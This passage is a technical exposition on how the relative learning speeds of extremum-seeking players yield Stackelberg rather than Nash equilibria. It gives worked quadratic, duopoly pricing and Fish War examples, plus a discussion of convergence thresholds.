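1. Lie-bracket averaging removes the follower's probe, which is the fastest motion. The follower now obeys dx₂/dt = −(α₂k₂/2) ∂J_F/∂x₂, while the leader still oscillates.
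2. Singular perturbation lets the follower settle at once, so x₂ equals h(x₁) at every moment of the leader's oscillation. The leader's equation now contains only x₁ and the reduced cost J_L(x₁, h(x₁)).
3. A second averaging removes the leader's probe and leaves dx₁/dt = −(α₁k₁/2) dJ_L/dx₁, with the total derivative.

The order matters because averaging the leader's probe before letting the follower settle removes the oscillation before the follower has reacted to it. This leaves ordinary gradient play, which rests at a Nash equilibrium.

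### A worked example

Ratto and colleagues test the scheme on the costs

J_L = ½x₁² + 2x₁x₂ and J_F = ½(x₂ − 2x₁ + 1.5)².

The follower's best response is h(x₁) = 2x₁ − 1.5. At the Nash equilibrium the leader's partial derivative, x₁ + 2x₂, is also zero, so the equilibrium is (0.6, −0.3) and the leader's cost is −0.18. A Stackelberg leader instead substitutes the follower's response into its own cost and minimises 4.5x₁² − 3x₁. The minimum is at x₁ = 1/3, so x₂ = −5/6 and the leader's cost is −0.5. The follower's cost is zero at both points, so in this example the leader gains without making the follower worse off.

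At intermediate speeds the players settle in between. Let λ be the rate at which the follower closes the gap to its best response, which is α₂k₂/2 in this game. A follower with this lag passes on only a fraction

s = λ²/(λ² + ω₁²)

of its full response in step with the leader's probe. To first order, the leader therefore measures x₁ + 2x₂ + 4s x₁, and the players come to rest at x₁ = 3/(5 + 4s). With the leader's probe at frequency 10, this gives the following results.

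| Follower's rate λ | x₁ | x₂ | Leader's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.600 | −0.300 | −0.180 |
| 1 | 0.595 | −0.309 | −0.191 |
| 10 | 0.429 | −0.643 | −0.459 |
| 25 | 0.355 | −0.790 | −0.498 |
| 100 | 0.335 | −0.830 | −0.500 |

The published Stackelberg simulation has α₁k₁ = 0.02, ω₁ = 10, α₂k₂ = 50 and ω₂ = 707, which corresponds to the row for λ = 25. The leader's probing frequency is meant to be much smaller than the follower's α₂k₂, and a factor of five barely meets that condition, but the leader already gets almost all the benefit of leading.

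### Why unequal gains are not enough

In the row for λ = 1, the follower's gain is 100 times the leader's, but the players stay close to the Nash equilibrium. The follower learns much faster than the leader but is much slower than the leader's probe, and what the leader measures depends only on the follower's speed relative to the probe. In gradient play, the players rest only where both partial derivatives are zero, whatever their positive gains.

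When a game has several Nash equilibria, unequal gains can still decide which one the players reach, as simulations in *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (2019) illustrate. In the earlier example, the shared cost (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₁² − 1)² has equilibria at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). If the players start at (0.5, −1), the slower player's starting point determines which equilibrium they reach. If player 1 learns far faster, it moves to −1 to match player 2, and both stay there. If player 2 learns far faster, it moves to 0.5 to match player 1, and both then move to (1, 1).

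Gains can also decide whether an equilibrium is stable, but not at a strict Nash equilibrium of a two-player game in which each player chooses one number. Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020) found in *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* that if such an equilibrium is stable for one ratio of gains, it is stable for all of them. Stability requires the trace and determinant of the pseudogradient's Jacobian to be positive after each row is multiplied by that player's gain. The trace is positive for any gains because both players' costs curve upwards, and changing the gains only multiplies the determinant by a positive number. The result fails when players choose several numbers each.

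Zero-sum games are a special case in which plain gradient play can find Stackelberg equilibria. The follower's cost is the negative of the leader's, so when the follower's slope is zero, ∂J_L/∂x₂ is also zero, and the leader's total and partial derivatives agree. Fiez and Ratliff (2020) proved in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* that a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium is stable once the ratio of the follower's gain to the leader's exceeds some finite value. Other kinds of resting points become unstable when this ratio is large enough.

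For example, let player 1 minimise −x₁² + 2x₁x₂ − ½x₂² while player 2 maximises it. The point (0, 0) is not a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 could lower its cost by moving either way. It is a Stackelberg equilibrium with player 1 as leader, since the best response x₂ = 2x₁ turns player 1's cost into x₁². The players move away from this point if their gains are equal, but converge to it if player 2 learns more than twice as fast as player 1.

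### Who would want to lead?

If the follower has a single best response, the leader never does worse than at the Nash equilibrium, since it could always choose its Nash action. But a player may do even better as the follower. In the duopoly, firm 2's best response rises by 0.5 for every unit of firm 1's price. If firm 2 responds within firm 1's oscillation, the prices settle at 50 and 40, the same prices a deceiver with δ = 0.5 would maintain.

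| | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 43.33 | 36.67 | 889 | 222 |
| Firm 1 leads | 50 | 40 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Firm 2 leads | 45 | 40 | 1,125 | 250 |

Whichever firm leads, both earn more than at the Nash equilibrium, and customers pay more. Each firm would prefer the other to lead, so each has a reason to learn faster than its rival and become the follower. If neither learns sufficiently faster than the other, they end up near the Nash equilibrium.

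Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, reach similar conclusions from an economic model in which firms reprice at different intervals. Prices lie between the simultaneous and the Stackelberg levels. When each firm's best price rises with its rival's, the faster firm charges less and earns more than the slower one. Firms that can choose how often to reprice choose different frequencies, because being faster or slower than the rival is more profitable than matching it.

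They also collected prices of allergy medicines at five large online retailers. Two could change prices within an hour, one did so daily and two weekly. The daily one charged about 10 per cent more than the fastest retailer for the same products, and the weekly ones about 30 per cent more. This fits the idea that slow firms lead, but these retailers can watch their rivals' prices, and nothing in the data shows that they learn by probing.

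Speed is more powerful when combined with commitment. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) models a fast firm that can partly commit to a pricing algorithm over several periods. The firm can then raise prices substantially on its own, even against a rival that maximises only its short-run profit. A follower in nested extremum seeking makes no such commitment and simply reduces its own current cost.

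Outside pricing, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues had already argued in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) that relative update speeds determine who leads. They studied a decision-maker who scores people and the people who adjust their behaviour to score better. They cite ride-hailing drivers as slow players who led a fast algorithm by logging off together, waiting for the platform to raise fares and then coming back.

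In one model, the decision-maker predicts outcomes by linear regression, and people can shift their features by a distance of at most B. When B = 2 and the vector of true coefficients has length one, a decision-maker that leads has a loss of 0.4 beyond unavoidable noise, and people raise their predictions by 0.4 on average. If the people lead instead, that loss falls to 0.25 and their average gain rises to 0.5, so both sides prefer the decision-maker to follow.

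### The Fish War

A follower can also lose heavily. In the Fish War, a standard example in game theory, two countries catch fish from a shared stock. Each wants a large catch but also wants fish to remain. Ratto and colleagues simulated the game with a stock of 1.259, and the simulation settled near either equilibrium, depending on the constants. The costs below follow from their formulas.

| | Leader's catch | Follower's catch | Leader's cost | Follower's cost |
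|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.82 | 0.39 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium | 1.194 | 0.019 | 0.50 | 4.78 |

The leader takes nearly everything because it learns that the follower cuts its catch whenever the leader raises its own.

The theorem assumes costs that are smooth for all real actions, so it does not cover this game, whose costs contain logarithms and are defined only while some fish remain. Ratto and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the mechanism still works locally. They also state that the constants satisfy the required ordering, but α₂k₂ is 5 and the leader's probing frequency is 20.

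The follower is nevertheless fast, because its learning rate also depends on the curvature of its cost. This rate, half of α₂k₂ times the curvature, is about 26 at the Nash equilibrium and more than 50,000 at the Stackelberg equilibrium, where the follower is very close to the limit set by the stock. The second value is far above the leader's probing frequency, as it should be, but it is also about 40 times the follower's own probing frequency of 1,414, so the first averaging step does not describe the motion there. The simulation shows that the equations can work in such a game, for reasons the proof does not cover.

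### How much faster must the follower be?

The proof gives sufficient values for the constants in terms of a small number υ, which controls the remaining error. With c, C₁, C₂ and C₃ as unspecified constants, the thresholds are

ω₁ > C₁/υ², k₂ > e^(2c/υ)/(C₂α₂) and ω₂ > C₃ exp(2e^(2c/υ)).

The follower's frequency thus grows doubly exponentially as υ shrinks. If all the constants were one, υ = 1 would require a frequency of about 2.6 million and υ = ½ about 10⁴⁷, which is faster than any machine could probe.

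In the quadratic simulation, the follower's probe was only about 71 times as fast as the leader's. The thresholds are probably so high because the proof allows for small errors compounding at the worst possible rate, although the follower's learning keeps correcting them. In the worked example, the error due to the follower's lag is about (4/27)(ω₁/λ)², so making the follower 1.4 times as fast roughly halves it. This calculation covers only one source of error in one game, but it suggests that a much better bound may exist.

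Even a ratio of 71 makes learning slow. With the constants used in the simulation, the leader's error takes about 18 of its own oscillations to fall to 37 per cent of its initial value, and the follower completes about 1,250 oscillations in that time. If the follower measured its cost once a minute, eight times per oscillation, those 1,250 oscillations would take about a week.

A leader can avoid the doubly exponential requirement by waiting. In the scheme of Zrnic and colleagues, the leader makes a small random change to its action, lets the follower take a number of gradient steps, and then measures its own cost for the bandit rule. They proved that a fixed number of steps can be enough to preserve the order of the leader's convergence rate, provided the follower always continues from where it stopped. For instance, 25 steps are enough when the follower's step size is 0.09 and the curvature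 of its cost lies between 1 and 10. However, their follower knows its own slope, which the follower in nested extremum seeking has to find by probing.

In two methods from 2026, the leader also waits for the followers to settle. In *Learning-Based Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking with Application to Demand-Side Energy Management* (2026), the leader compares its cost at its current action and at a randomly shifted one, each time after the followers have reached equilibrium. The method is guaranteed only to converge towards a point where the slope of the leader's cost is zero, which may not be its best action. *Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization* (2026) makes the same comparison after adding an incentive term to the followers' game. Such a term can single out one response when the followers have several equilibria. In both methods, the leader must know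 when the followers have settled, which is unnecessary in nested extremum seeking because both players keep moving.

The theorem of Ratto and colleagues covers two players with one action each, and they leave longer chains of leaders and followers to future work. If every further level had to be 71 times as fast as the one above it, three levels would already span a factor of about 5,000. The theorem also requires the leader's reduced cost to be strongly convex. (As printed, the assumption sets this cost to zero at the optimum, but it must mean the slope, since the cost in their own example is −0.5 there.)

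The follower's best response must also be smooth, which excludes a firm that stops raising its price at a legal maximum. With such a follower, the leader's reduced cost has a kink. Williams (2026), in *Multivariable Extremum Seeking for Locally Lipschitz Objectives*, proved that extremum seeking can work for a single agent whose cost has kinks. The proof covers only costs that respond at once, so it does not yet apply to a leader whose follower needs time to react.
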